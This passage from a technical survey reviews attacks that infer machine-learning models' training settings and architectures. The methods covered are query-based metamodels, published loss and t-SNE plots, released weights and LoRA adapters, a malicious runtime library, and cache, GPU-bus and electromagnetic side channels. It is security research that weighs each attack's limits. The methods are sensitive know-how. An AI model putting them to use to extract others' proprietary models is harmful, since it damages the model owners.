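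Every network was trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) with a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.5. Momentum is the share of the previous adjustment that carries over into the next one. Because these values were fixed, the study does not show whether an attacker can recover the learning rate or momentum. It does not show this for λ either, which is not among the twelve attributes.

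Fixing the learning rate may also have made the batch size easier to recover. Small batches make each adjustment to the network's weights noisier, and a high learning rate amplifies the noise. If an owner changed both, the network's answers might resemble those of one with a different batch size and the usual learning rate. The 50.4 per cent figure applies to an attacker who already knows every training setting outside the list.

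### When the target returns less

Many services don't return a full set of probabilities. Kennen-o still averaged 69.7 per cent accuracy when it was given only a ranking of the ten digits, so most of the information lies in the order rather than the exact values. Its accuracy fell to 39.5 per cent when it was given only the top label, less than five points above chance.

The fall occurs because the networks give nearly identical answers. Each network classified at least 98 per cent of the validation images correctly, and the queries came from the same set, so on average no more than about two answers in 100 differ from the correct digit. The second most likely digit varies much more between networks. Oh and colleagues found that accuracy jumped as soon as the target returned two labels instead of one, and rose by smaller amounts with each further label.

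They also conclude that 100 single-label answers reveal a great deal, but that result, an average of 54.4 per cent, depends on using the least likely digit as the label. A service that returns a single label would normally return the most likely one.

An attacker can use crafted queries to recover some of the information lost when a model returns only its top label. With one image and one top label, kennen-i detected max pooling 94.8 per cent of the time and the filter width 88.5 per cent of the time. Both settings affect how a network handles spatial patterns, which a specially designed image can exploit. Kennen-i was much less accurate for the optimiser (45.7 per cent) and batch size (37.0 per cent). These two figures are not an upper limit, because an attacker could send many crafted images and combine the top labels. Oh and colleagues report results for this approach, kennen-io, only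 with full outputs.

### Targets that differ from the attacker's networks

So far, the targets came from the same pool as the networks that trained the metamodel. A real owner may have chosen something the attacker did not try. To test this, Oh and colleagues withheld some options from the metamodel's training and used only targets that had them. They measured how much of the advantage over chance survived:

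$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{withheld}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{same pool}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

When the metamodel had seen only networks with two or three layers of each kind and the targets had four, kennen-o kept 77.1 per cent of its advantage and kennen-io 80.7 per cent. The largest loss came from withholding both an optimiser and a batch size. The metamodel trained on networks that used plain stochastic gradient descent or Adam with batches of 64 or 128, while the targets used RMSprop with batches of 256. In this test kennen-o kept 64.2 per cent of its advantage, as its accuracy fell from about 76 to about 61 per cent.

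These scores leave out the withheld settings because a metamodel can't predict an option missing from its list. If the owner used RMSprop and the attacker trained no networks with it, the metamodel will always get the optimiser wrong, even if it gets the number of layers right. An attacker who wants to identify the optimiser must therefore guess in advance which ones the owner may have used.

Accuracy falls further when the target was trained on different data from the attacker's networks. In *DREAM*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a metamodel of the same kind on networks that classify cartoons. It was right about 80 per cent of the time on targets also trained on cartoons, but only about 40 per cent of the time, close to chance, on targets trained on photographs or sketches of the same seven categories. The attacker's networks and the target give different answers because they learned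 from different images, and the metamodel cannot separate that difference from the effect of the settings.

### Doing without the target's training data

The DREAM method tries to remove the effect of the training images before it predicts the settings. The attacker trains networks on several domains, which are collections of images in different styles with the same categories. One network, the generator G, converts each classifier's answers into a shorter list of features. For each domain i there is a discriminator Dᵢ, a network that estimates from those features whether the classifier trained on domain i. Training sets the generator against each discriminator:

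$$\min_{G} \max_{D_i} \; \mathbb{E}_{o \in O_i}\big[\ln p_i(o)\big] + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{E}_{o \in O_j}\big[\ln\big(1 - p_i(o)\big)\big]$$

Here o is one classifier's answers, pᵢ(o) is Dᵢ's estimate of the probability that this classifier was trained on domain i, and Oᵢ is the set of answers from classifiers trained on that domain. The discriminator is trained to recognise the domain from the features, while the generator is trained to make this harder. If training succeeds, the features no longer show which images a classifier learned from. Another network predicts the settings from these features, and the generator's objective includes its error to keep the generator from removing information about the settings along with information about the domain.

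Li and colleagues used three domains of pictures and four of handwritten digits. In each test, they held out one domain for the targets and trained on the others. The classifiers varied in the eight settings from the earlier experiment (with batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128) and in whether they used batch normalisation. The baseline in the table is a kennen-o metamodel given answers from the same training domains, with no step to remove the differences between them.

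| Target's training images | kennen-o type, average | DREAM, average | DREAM, optimiser | DREAM, batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 47.5% | 52.4% | 40.5% | 47.8% |
| Cartoons | 45.9% | 48.7% | 38.3% | 45.0% |
| Sketches | 43.3% | 51.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% |
| Digits (MNIST) | 50.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% | 39.0% |
| Digits (EMNIST) | 50.1% | 56.9% | 47.4% | 41.0% |
| Digits (DIDA) | 45.1% | 50.7% | 42.1% | 40.2% |
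| Digits (USPS) | 44.2% | 48.0% | 40.4% | 38.4% |
| Chance | 39.8% | 39.8% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

DREAM beat the simpler metamodel in all seven tests, by about five points on average, but this closed less than half of the gap to the 80 per cent that an attacker with the right data could reach. DREAM was wrong about the optimiser and the batch size more than half the time in every test, so an attacker who relied on its answer for the optimiser would usually have trained shadow models with the wrong one. Accuracy was again high only for particular settings, such as batch normalisation, where DREAM did best and reached 91.0 per cent for one of the digit domains.

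The attacker still needs to know the target's categories and have images of them from more than one source. Li and colleagues argue that cloud services usually disclose their categories. When they gave the attacker images for five of the target's seven categories, the average for sketches fell only from 51.5 to 50.0 per cent.

The targets in the picture tests were poor classifiers. The photograph domain has only 1,670 images, and a typical network trained on it was right about 60 per cent of the time. An attacker would have little reason to steal the settings of such a model, and the results may not hold for better ones. Better classifiers agree with each other more often, which could leave fewer differences from which to infer their settings.

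### Does the cost rule out larger models?

Even for digit recognition, an attacker who has the data and only wants good settings should search for them directly rather than build a metamodel. The exhaustive search described earlier would take nine GPU-days, while Oh and colleagues used 40 to create the metamodel's training set. The metamodel is worthwhile if the attacker wants to know about one particular target, or has many targets with the same task, since each additional target requires only about 100 queries.

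The total training time grows with the size of the networks. If each network took one GPU-day to train, 10,000 of them would take more than 27 GPU-years. For DREAM, Li and colleagues trained 10,000 networks per domain, which came to 30,000 for the pictures and 40,000 for the digits.

Oh and colleagues faced this limit when they moved to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They downloaded 19 networks instead of training their own, and predicted only which of five architecture families each one belonged to. They repeatedly held out one network from each family and trained kennen-o on the remaining 14. Its predictions were correct 90.4 per cent of the time with 100 queries and 94.8 per cent with 1,000, compared with 20 per cent by chance. A later section covers how they used the predicted family to build adversarial examples.

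Fourteen networks can be enough to answer a coarse question about a model. *Stealing the Invisible* (2024) trained 30 networks, ten for each of three architectures, and compared their five most likely labels for an adversarial image. Networks with the same architecture did not always agree, but a well-chosen image still separated some pairs of architectures. *Tracing Hyperparameter Dependencies for Model Parsing via Learnable Graph Pooling Network* (2023) predicted the architecture hyperparameters and loss functions of existing image generators, including diffusion models, from the images they produced. The loss function is a training choice, so methods that rely on existing models can infer more than architecture.

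Oh and colleagues varied each setting of the digit networks independently, so the metamodel could learn how the optimiser alone affects the answers. Downloaded models differ in many respects at once, and extra computing power cannot fix this. If every model from one family in the collection used the same optimiser, a metamodel could predict the optimiser perfectly by recognising the family. It would then fail on a target from that family trained with a different optimiser.

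An attacker might save compute by training the metamodel on small networks and applying it to a large target. There is some reason to think this could work, since larger networks have been found to follow a similar path through training to smaller ones, only faster. Direct evidence is limited, because the largest step that Oh and colleagues tested was from three layers of each kind to four.

With language models, researchers have mostly tried to identify the model rather than infer its training settings. *LLMmap* (2024) sends a set of chosen prompts to an application and uses a trained classifier to identify which model and version it runs on. The procedure resembles kennen-o, but the classifier's labels are the names of existing models, so it doesn't require training thousands of new ones. *Invisible Traces* (2025), which builds on LLMmap, looks for prompts that different models answer differently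 and that the same model answers consistently under different configurations. The second requirement makes these prompts poorly suited to recovering the configuration, because the answers hardly depend on it.

The choice of queries also seems to matter more for generative models than it did for digit classifiers. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026) represents each model by its answers to a set of queries and studies how well those answers reveal a property of the model. It links the number of queries to the risk of misclassification and shows that better-chosen queries can reduce the number needed. This reduces the effort of querying the target, which was already small in the digit experiments. A metamodel for batch size or optimiser would still need many large models with known and varied training settings, which the paper does not supply.

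The original method is therefore impractical for inferring the training settings of a large language model trained from scratch. The settings of a fine-tuning run seem a more realistic target, because fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset) takes far less compute, and an attacker could repeat it many times with a small model. For a model trained from scratch, identifying the version may be more useful, because the attacker can then look up whatever its developer has published about the training.

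## What do published plots, released weights and training software give away?

A developer who leaves the batch size out of a paper may still publish a figure that depends on it. In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Words*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) predicted networks' architectures, optimisers and batch sizes from screenshots of such figures, without querying the networks. Released weights contain more detailed traces of training. An attacker who has tampered with the training software can read the settings directly.

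### Predicting settings from a figure

Zhang and colleagues used two kinds of plot that are common in machine learning papers. A loss plot shows the error on the training and test data as training proceeds. A t-SNE plot (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) shows how a finished network groups its inputs. To make one, the owner feeds in test images and records the output of the second-to-last layer for each image, a long list of numbers known as an embedding. The t-SNE algorithm then draws one dot per image and tries to put images with similar embeddings close together. If pᵢⱼ is the similarity of embeddings i and j, and **u**ᵢ is the position of dot i, it moves the dots to minimise

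$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \ln \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \|\mathbf{u}_i - \mathbf{u}_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{s \neq t} (1 + \|\mathbf{u}_s - \mathbf{u}_t\|^2)^{-1}}$$

The numerator of q is 1/2 for two dots one unit apart and 1/10 for two dots three units apart, so the sum is large when similar images end up far apart. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours of each image count as similar.

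The attack works like the metamodels described earlier, but takes a plot as input instead of the target's answers. For each of three image collections, Zhang and colleagues trained 2,250 shadow models and 750 targets, with settings drawn at random from short lists. They plotted every shadow model and trained an image classifier to predict a model's settings from its plot. The attacker needs data from the same distribution as the target's training data, but does not need to know which images the owner plotted.

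The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The architecture was one of six from the ResNet, MobileNet and DenseNet families. The optimiser was Adam or stochastic gradient descent, and the batch size was 64, 128, 256 or 512.

| Setting | Chance | t-SNE plot | t-SNE plot, other settings known | Loss plot with axes | Loss plot without axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
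| Architecture | 16.7% | 77.1% | 92.8% | 87.1% | 78.4% |
| Optimiser | 50.0% | 96.1% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 96.7% |
| Batch size | 25.0% | 60.5% | 77.4% | 91.4% | 90.5% |

The paper's introduction gives an accuracy of 92.8 per cent for inferring the architecture, but that figure assumes the attacker already knows the optimiser and the batch size. Zhang and colleagues call this assumption less realistic, but it fits the common case in which a paper states every setting except one.

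Batch size was much easier to predict from a loss plot than from a t-SNE plot. A heat map of the regions that influenced the classifier highlighted mostly the first ten recorded points of the curve, or about two epochs. With 20,000 training images, a network updates its weights 313 times per epoch at a batch size of 64 and 40 times at a batch size of 512, so how fast the loss falls early on may reveal the batch size. The learning rate also affects this part of the curve, but Zhang and colleagues did not try to predict it.

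t-SNE plots probably reveal the optimiser because it affects how many of the embedding values are zero. On CIFAR-10, 68.6 per cent of the values were zero in networks trained with Adam and 52.6 per cent in those trained with stochastic gradient descent. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the two shares were nearly equal in the networks that Zhang and colleagues checked, and accuracy in predicting the optimiser fell to 72.9 per cent.

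The attack was less accurate on networks that were more alike. Zhang and colleagues built simple convolutional networks that differed in eight settings, much like the digit networks of Oh and colleagues. From t-SNE plots, they identified the activation function 92.4 per cent of the time, the number of fully connected layers 81.9 per cent, the optimiser 70.3 per cent and the batch size 37.8 per cent. Accuracy for dropout was 54.2 per cent, hardly better than chance. Oh and colleagues had detected dropout far more reliably from full outputs. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a t-SNE plot evidently loses some of the information in a network's outputs.

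A direct comparison on CIFAR-10 gave a similar result. With 100 queries and full probabilities, a metamodel identified the architecture 93.8 per cent of the time, against 77.1 per cent for the t-SNE plot. With only the top label, the metamodel's accuracy was 67.4 per cent, lower than the plot's. The top label was more informative than it was for the digit networks, perhaps because the CIFAR-10 networks are right only about 73 per cent of the time and so disagree more often.

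### When the attacker's plots do not match

A classifier trained on plots of CIFAR-10 networks identified the architecture of networks trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, only 22.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for random guessing. Adding plots of about 110 shadow models trained on SVHN raised accuracy to 60.3 per cent. Using those 110 models alone gave 50.2 per cent, so the CIFAR-10 plots helped somewhat, but they added almost nothing once the attacker had about 560 SVHN models.

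The attack's accuracy also depends on how the owner draws the plot. When the attacker's plots used the default perplexity of 30 and the target's used 5, accuracy was 17.3 per cent, no better than guessing. When the target's used 80, it was 47.3 per cent. The number of dots matters too. A classifier trained on plots of 2,000 images was right 44.1 per cent of the time on plots of 4,000, but training it on plots of three different sizes raised this to 70.4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as robust to these settings, which is true only if the attacker matches them or trains on a range of them. An attacker can estimate the number of dots from the figure. Perplexity is harder to judge by eye, although many owners probably leave it at the default.

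They did not test targets whose architecture was missing from the attacker's list. As with a metamodel, the classifier would get the architecture wrong, and its predictions for the optimiser and batch size might also be less accurate. An experiment on graph neural networks, which process data such as citation links between papers, suggests that the classifier can adapt to new architectures from a few examples. A classifier trained on plots of image networks identified the type of graph network 87.1 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on only three shadow models, one for each candidate.

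Many authors who publish plots also publish their settings, which limits the need for the attack, but the settings are often incomplete. In an informal search of four security conferences since 2017, Zhang and colleagues found 37 machine learning papers with code repositories, only 13 of which included weights and hyperparameters of any kind.

### Settings inferred from released weights

The formula for λ in Wang and Gong's attack needs the training data as well as the weights. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) tried to infer other settings from the weights alone. They trained 16,000 small convolutional networks with randomly chosen settings on five image datasets, then trained classifiers to predict each network's settings from its weights.

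In a set of networks with the same architecture and 92,868 weights each, the classifiers predicted the dataset, the optimiser, the activation function, the initialisation (the rule that sets the starting weights) and whether training used augmentation (random changes to the images, such as rotation). Eilertsen and colleagues describe the accuracy as "fairly high" for all of these but not for batch size, which was also the hardest of the eight settings to recover from the answers of digit networks. They did not try to predict the learning rate, although it varied between networks.

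A much simpler method did nearly as well for the dataset, the optimiser and the activation function. It summarises each layer with a few statistics, such as the mean, variance and percentiles of its weights, and applies a linear classifier to them. The most useful statistics for identifying the optimiser came from the biases of the convolutional layers, and those for the activation function came from the running averages that batch normalisation stores in the fully connected layers. An attacker can calculate all of these from a downloaded file without running the network.

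An attacker can also work from only part of the file, without knowing the architecture. In a second experiment, the networks had six to ten layers and between about 20,000 and 390,000 weights, and each classifier received only 5,000 consecutive weights from an unknown position. The classifiers still recovered a good deal of information, and initialisation was the easiest to recognise. Some of that success may be due to the initialisation rules tested. One rule set every starting weight to 0.1 and another drew them from an unusually wide range, and both led to much worse networks than the two standard rules. The owner of a well-tuned model would probably have used one of the standard rules, which may be harder to tell apart.

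Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, extended the approach to the learning rate, the dropout rate and λ. This is difficult partly because very different lists of weights can describe the same network. The 100 hidden units of a digit network can be reordered without changing its predictions, as long as their connections move with them, which gives about 10¹⁵⁸ equivalent lists. Schürholt and colleagues trained a network to compress lists of weights into short summaries, and showed it reordered copies so that it would learn to ignore the order. They then predicted the settings from the summaries, and report better results than earlier methods. But the networks they studied were tiny. Those with varied learning rates, dropout and λ had 4,970 parameters, and some of the others had only 100.

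Both studies need thousands of networks trained on the same task instead of the target's exact training data. The cost of training them, a problem raised in the previous section, may explain why evidence for large models is scarce, even though *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes a whole field that applies machine learning to collections of trained models. According to *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026), existing benchmarks for predicting properties from weights concentrate on small image classifiers and on networks that each encode a single signal, such as one image. The paper adds two collections of small language models, but its tasks are to estimate the mixture of training texts, detect fine-tuning and find the weights that fine-tuning changed, not to predict the optimiser or the learning rate.

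### What fine-tuned weights reveal about the data

Fine-tuned models are easier to study this way. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) estimated the number of images used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Dataset size is not a hyperparameter, but the method shows how training leaves a measurable trace.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to each weight matrix, in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

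$$W' = W + BA$$

For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a rank of 32, B and A together have 64,000 entries instead of a million. People often share these compact corrections, called adapters, online. Salama and colleagues found that adapters trained on fewer images made larger changes to the weights, probably because the model overfits a small set faster. They described each layer by the singular values of its correction, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions. They matched each layer to the most similar layer among the attacker's own adapters and counted that adapter's dataset size as one vote.

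| Possible numbers of images | Chance | Accuracy | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 16.7% | 69.3% | 0.36 images |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 16.7% | 86.1% | 1.48 images |
| 1, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 20.0% | 91.9% | 41.8 images |

Accuracy is higher for larger sets because the possible sizes are further apart. For sets of up to 50 images, just six adapters trained on a single subject, one for each possible size, were enough for about 80 per cent accuracy.

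The attacker's adapters have to resemble the target's. When the fine-tuning also used mirror images of the training pictures, accuracy for sets of up to 50 images fell from 86.1 to 59.7 per cent. A higher learning rate could also produce larger corrections, which the attacker might mistake for a sign of a smaller dataset. Salama and colleagues held the learning rate fixed when they measured the relationship between correction size and dataset size. Their results therefore apply best to an attacker who already knows the training recipe, or can guess it because most people follow the same tutorial.

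*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates what share of a fine-tuning set came from each of several categories, such as news topics. This mixture is closer to a hyperparameter, since developers often choose it deliberately. The attacker needs the weights before and after fine-tuning and labelled samples from the same source as the data. The method blends the two sets of weights in 15 different proportions to imitate the unknown course of training. At each blend, it measures how far a training step on samples from each category would move the model towards its final weights. A category whose samples move the model far in that direction probably made up a large share of the data. A small network, trained on fine-tuning runs with known mixtures, converts these measurements into estimated shares.

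The estimated shares were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for the language model BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for an attacker who assumes equal shares. Both models are small and several years old, and each fine-tuning set had only 5,000 examples. Huang and colleagues report that the method also works on models whose training stopped early or ran too long, so it seems to depend less on the training recipe than Salama and colleagues' method.

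Some attacks on training data assume that the attacker knows how the model was trained. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) looks for data that would be as effective for fine-tuning as the data the developer used, and assumes that the attacker knows the original weights, the optimiser and the number of training steps. If the developer had kept the optimiser and number of steps secret, an attacker who stole them could use them directly in this attack.

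### Compromised training software

The attacks described so far use traces that untampered training leaves by accident. In *(A)iSpy*, published in July 2026, the attacker compromises the supply chain by getting the owner to install a malicious runtime library, the software that runs a model's computations on the hardware. While the model trains, the library records the recipe and leaks it through the finished model. An accomplice then recovers it from the released weights or, if the owner publishes only an interface, from the model's answers. The paper claims recovery without bit errors in 19 combinations of model and dataset, covering different language generation tasks.

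The library reads the true settings and only has to pass them on, so the 19 successes show how reliably it does that, not what an outsider could infer from a model trained with clean software. This accuracy therefore can't be compared with the percentages for plots and weights. An owner whose software is clean faces no risk from this attack, however many plots, weights or answers they publish.

According to the paper, finding a competitive recipe for the open language model LLaMA-2-7B takes up to 20 days of GPU compute, whereas the library can record the recipe in under a second. Twenty days on one GPU would be far too little to train the model from scratch, so the estimate presumably refers to fine-tuning. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, 20 days would cost $960. That is a small return for an attack that needs a convincing malicious library, a victim who installs it and an accomplice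 who knows how to retrieve the result. The attack makes more economic sense if one library reaches many victims, or if the recipe belongs to a much larger training run.

The necessary access is rare, but *(A)iSpy* cites as precedents a backdoor in the compression software XZ Utils and a compromise of LiteLLM, a package that developers use to connect to language models. A later section covers defences for software supply chains and for plots.

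### How much access each method needs

| Source | Access to the target | What the attacker prepares | Settings recovered in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published plot | A screenshot | Shadow models trained on similar data and plotted in a similar way | Architecture, optimiser, batch size |
| Released weights | Some or all of the weights | Thousands of small networks with known settings | Optimiser, activation function, initialisation, augmentation; in tiny networks also learning rate and λ |
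| Compromised library | Code that runs during training | A malicious library and an accomplice | The training recipe, exactly |

Plots are the easiest of the three to obtain, but they give the least certain predictions of the hyperparameters. An attacker with only a plot may still have the most use for those predictions, because they lack the weights and have to train their own models. They will already have trained shadow models with many combinations of hyperparameters for the plot attack, and can reuse those that match the prediction.

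For someone who has the weights, the optimiser or learning rate is mainly useful for training shadow models or reconstructing data.

An attacker who controls a compromised library would gain even less from using the stolen settings against the same model. The library can read the training examples as they pass through, and *(A)iSpy* also describes how it can change what the model learns. Leaking a whole dataset would be much harder than leaking a few numbers, but the attacker still has more direct ways to harm the model than a grey-box attack. The stolen settings are more useful to them for training their own model.

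## What can be learned from the hardware a model runs on?

Side channels such as running time, power use and memory traffic can reveal much of a network's architecture, often without the attacker seeing any of the model's outputs. Training hyperparameters such as the learning rate and optimiser are much harder to recover this way because they are not used after training.

### From a multiplication to a layer

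Most of the computation in a prediction is matrix multiplication. The digit network described earlier multiplies its 784 pixel values by a 784 × 100 table of weights, then multiplies the 100 results by a 100 × 10 table. An observer who detects two matrix multiplications can conclude that the network has two layers of weights. The first matrix multiplication takes 78,400 individual multiplications and the second takes 1,000. With 200 hidden units, both numbers would double and their ratio would stay the same, so only the absolute times would reveal the width. The observer therefore has to know how fast the hardware is, for example from timing their own networks on the same kind of machine.

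Software libraries make the sizes easier to measure. They split large matrices into blocks that fit in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2020), in *Cache Telepathy*, estimate the size of a matrix by counting its blocks. In OpenBLAS, one of the two libraries they attacked, the code fixes the block size P, and the last two blocks split the remainder equally and finish sooner. If the observer counts c blocks along one side of a matrix, the length of that side is approximately

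$$m \approx (c - 2)P + 2P \, \frac{t_{\text{last}}}{t_{\text{full}}}$$

where the two times are those for a last block and a full one. For example, five blocks of up to 500 rows, with the last two taking 60 per cent of the usual time, give 1,500 + 600 = 2,100 rows. If the side is shorter than two blocks, there is no full block for comparison and the observer gets only a range.

An observer can often narrow the range because layer dimensions are whole numbers and must be consistent with one another. In a convolutional layer, the library writes out each filter as a row of D × R² numbers, where R is the filter's width and D is the number of filters in the previous layer. In one layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, Yan and colleagues measured D as 118 and the row length as somewhere between 68 and 384. A width of 1 would give a row of 118 and a width of 2 would give 472, so the width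 must be 1. They also assume that filter counts are multiples of 64, so they round 118 to 128.

An attacker can use the same reasoning to find where the network shrinks its images. Between two parts of ResNet-50, the number of positions in each channel fell from about 3,072 to between 524 and 1,536. Height and width shrink by the same whole number, so the ratio between the two counts must be a perfect square, and only 4 fits. Dividing 3,072 by 4 gives 768 positions, close to the true 784.

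Some details of the architecture remain ambiguous. Max pooling and a stride of 2 (moving the filter two pixels at a time) shrink the image equally, so an attacker can't tell from the sizes which one the owner used. An unusually long pause between two multiplications suggests a shortcut, a connection that adds in the output of an earlier layer, but more than one earlier layer may have the right dimensions. Each unresolved choice between two options doubles the number of candidate architectures, so nine such choices leave 512 candidates.

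### Sharing a processor with the target

Yan and colleagues tested the attack on a desktop workstation with a four-core Intel processor. The target and the attacker's program ran on separate cores that shared the largest cache. The attacker's program timed its own memory accesses to detect which part of the library the target had just used. One version of the attack, Flush+Reload, requires both programs to share a single copy of the library in memory, which most cloud providers prevent. The other, Prime+Probe, doesn't require a shared copy but produces noisier measurements.

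The table shows how many candidate architectures remained for ResNet-50 and VGG-16, another well-known image network.

| Library and version of the attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.4 × 10¹² | 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS, either version | 16 | 512 |
| Intel MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| Intel MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The attack on ResNet-50 fails in the last row, which is the most relevant to a cloud service that uses Intel's library, MKL. MKL handles small matrices with a different procedure, which Prime+Probe could not track. The reductions are also less impressive than they look, because the starting numbers count every combination of filter number and filter width from a fixed list, whereas real designers mostly reuse a few published designs. An attacker who guessed that the target was a standard ResNet would have started with a short list.

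Yan and colleagues estimate that training every candidate would cost about $2,000 for 16 networks, $74,000 for 512 and $884,000 for 6,144, assuming two GPU-days per network at $3 an hour. They also argue that the remaining candidates behave much like the target. If so, an attacker may not need to train them all, because one of them might be close enough for a shadow model.

When a target uses a published architecture, recognising it is easier than reconstructing it. In *EZClone*, O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2023) identified with 100 per cent accuracy which of 36 standard image architectures a GPU was running, using only three features of its activity profile. A revised version of the paper, *InferNet* (2023), reports that coarse measurements such as memory use and clock speed are enough, and that the attacker does not need administrator rights. Like a metamodel, however, such a classifier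 cannot identify an architecture that is not on its list.

### Listening to a GPU's memory traffic

Counting blocks works less well on GPUs, which can compute a convolution in several ways and select one as the program runs. A GPU carries out each layer as a series of small programs called kernels, and a typical network launches between 65 and 1,500 of them. *DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker with physical access who taps the connections between the GPU, its memory and the main processor. The attacker sees how long each kernel runs, how much data it reads and writes, and at which addresses. Encrypting the data would not stop the attack, because the attacker never uses the data's contents.

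To reconstruct the architecture, the attacker first uses a neural network borrowed from speech recognition to translate the sequence of kernels into a sequence of layers. A single kernel is ambiguous, like a single sound in speech, and classifying each one separately gets about 30 per cent wrong. The order helps, because a convolution usually comes before a normalisation step or an activation function and rarely before a fully connected layer. The attacker then connects the layers by matching the addresses that one layer writes to with those that another reads from, and finally works out the layer sizes from the amounts of data.

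Hu and colleagues trained the translator on randomly generated networks, from a pool of 8,500, so it does not depend on a list of known architectures. They measured its errors as the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct a predicted sequence, divided by the number of layers. An error rate of 0.04 means four corrections per 100 layers. The 2019 preprint, *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, reports these rates:

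| Target | Error rate |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.040 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.068 |
| Inception | 0.117 |
| NASNet (large) | 0.132 |

Errors were more common in networks with complicated connections, which are also the ones an attacker is least likely to guess. Size estimates were up to 98 per cent accurate for most types of layer, but worse for fully connected layers. In a full reconstruction of ResNet-18, the method missed one normalisation layer, wrongly added one activation function, and left several possible sets of dimensions. A later section covers the adversarial examples that Hu and colleagues built from the result.

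They used Nvidia's profiling software on a K40 GPU to supply the figures that a physical tap on the wires would have produced. When they added 30 per cent random noise to the amounts of data read and written, the average error rate on the validation networks doubled from 0.08 to 0.16. This test covers imprecise measurements but not missing or reordered ones, which a real tap might also produce.

*Hermes Attack* (2020) comes closer to a real attack. It used a commercial analyser to record traffic between the main processor and three different Nvidia GPUs, then reordered the packets and filtered out noise. The attacker also reads the packets' contents, which include the model's weights, and the paper claims to reconstruct entire models without loss of accuracy. If the connection is unencrypted, an attacker with this access has little reason to infer the architecture from timing and addresses.

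### Electromagnetic emissions

Chips emit electromagnetic radiation whose strength varies with the operation and the numbers involved. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) used this to recover the number of layers, the number of units in each, the activation functions and the weights of small fully connected networks. To find a weight, the attacker sends known inputs, predicts the emissions for each possible value of the weight, and picks the value whose predictions correlate best with the measurements. The attacker can tell activation functions apart by how long they take, since a sigmoid requires an exponential while ReLU only replaces negative numbers with zero.

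The devices were microcontrollers, simple chips that carry out the multiplications largely one after another. Even on these chips, the pattern of units does not always show where one layer ends and the next begins. *BlackJack* (2023), which replicated the attack to test a defence, notes that the attacker also uses the correlations to find these boundaries. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) lists several details the attack did not recover, including the filter size, stride and padding (the border of zeros added around an image) of convolutional layers, and reports that recovering weights failed on a 32-bit microcontroller.

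Kurian and colleagues attacked a more powerful commercial chip, Google's Edge TPU, which runs neural networks in small devices. They placed a probe over the chip and recorded its emissions during a prediction. To identify the first layer, the attacker runs every plausible version of it on the same kind of device and compares the recordings with the target's. The list has 5,528 versions:

- 432 convolutions
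- 48 depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately
- 48 pooling layers
- 5,000 fully connected layers

The attacker then fixes the best match as the first layer and repeats the process for the second.

Identifying layers one at a time keeps the number of comparisons manageable. A layer's emissions depend on the size of its input, and therefore on all the layers before it. A classifier trained in advance would have to distinguish about 31 million combinations for two layers. Building on the layers already identified takes 5,528 comparisons per layer, or 276,400 for a network of 50 layers. For the first layer of the image network MobileNet V1, the best match was the correct one, a convolution with eight filters of width 3 and a stride of 2.

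Kurian and colleagues report 99.91 per cent accuracy in tests on models including MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50. The method recovers each layer's type, size, stride, padding and activation function. It has more trouble with connections between distant layers, because the recording shows when the network adds or joins two outputs but looks much the same whichever earlier layer supplied the second one.

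The attacker in this test knows the software environment, can load their own models onto the device, and can set the target model's weights to zero. Kurian and colleagues still call this a black-box setting because the chip's internal design is secret. But someone who can alter the model's weights may also be able to read its layers from the same file. The attack makes most sense when the model file is encrypted, but then it is less clear how the attacker would set the weights to zero.

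### Greater distance and larger models

An attacker may not have to open the device. In *Peering Inside the Black Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues recorded emissions from five high-end consumer GPUs at distances of up to 6 metres, and they say the attack works through walls. They report 97.6 per cent accuracy in separating the layers and 94.0 per cent in estimating their settings. If 94.0 per cent is the share of settings estimated correctly, a copy of a 50-layer network with three settings per layer would contain about nine errors. Such a copy is probably accurate enough to identify the family of architectures, but not to load stolen weights into.

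Most of these tests used image networks. *Energon* (2025) looks for traces of the structure of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, in a GPU's power use and temperature. Two properties of transformers should help an attacker. They usually stack many identical blocks, so a few numbers describe most of the architecture. A language model also repeats the same computation for every token it generates, so the attacker can average out noise.

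The way providers run large language models makes this kind of attack harder. A service often combines requests from many users, which changes the matrix sizes from moment to moment, and splits the model across several processors. An attacker would have to separate the effects of the architecture from those of the traffic while observing only part of the model. The high accuracy on single image networks is therefore weak evidence that anyone could reconstruct a large commercial language model from its hardware.

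### Getting close enough

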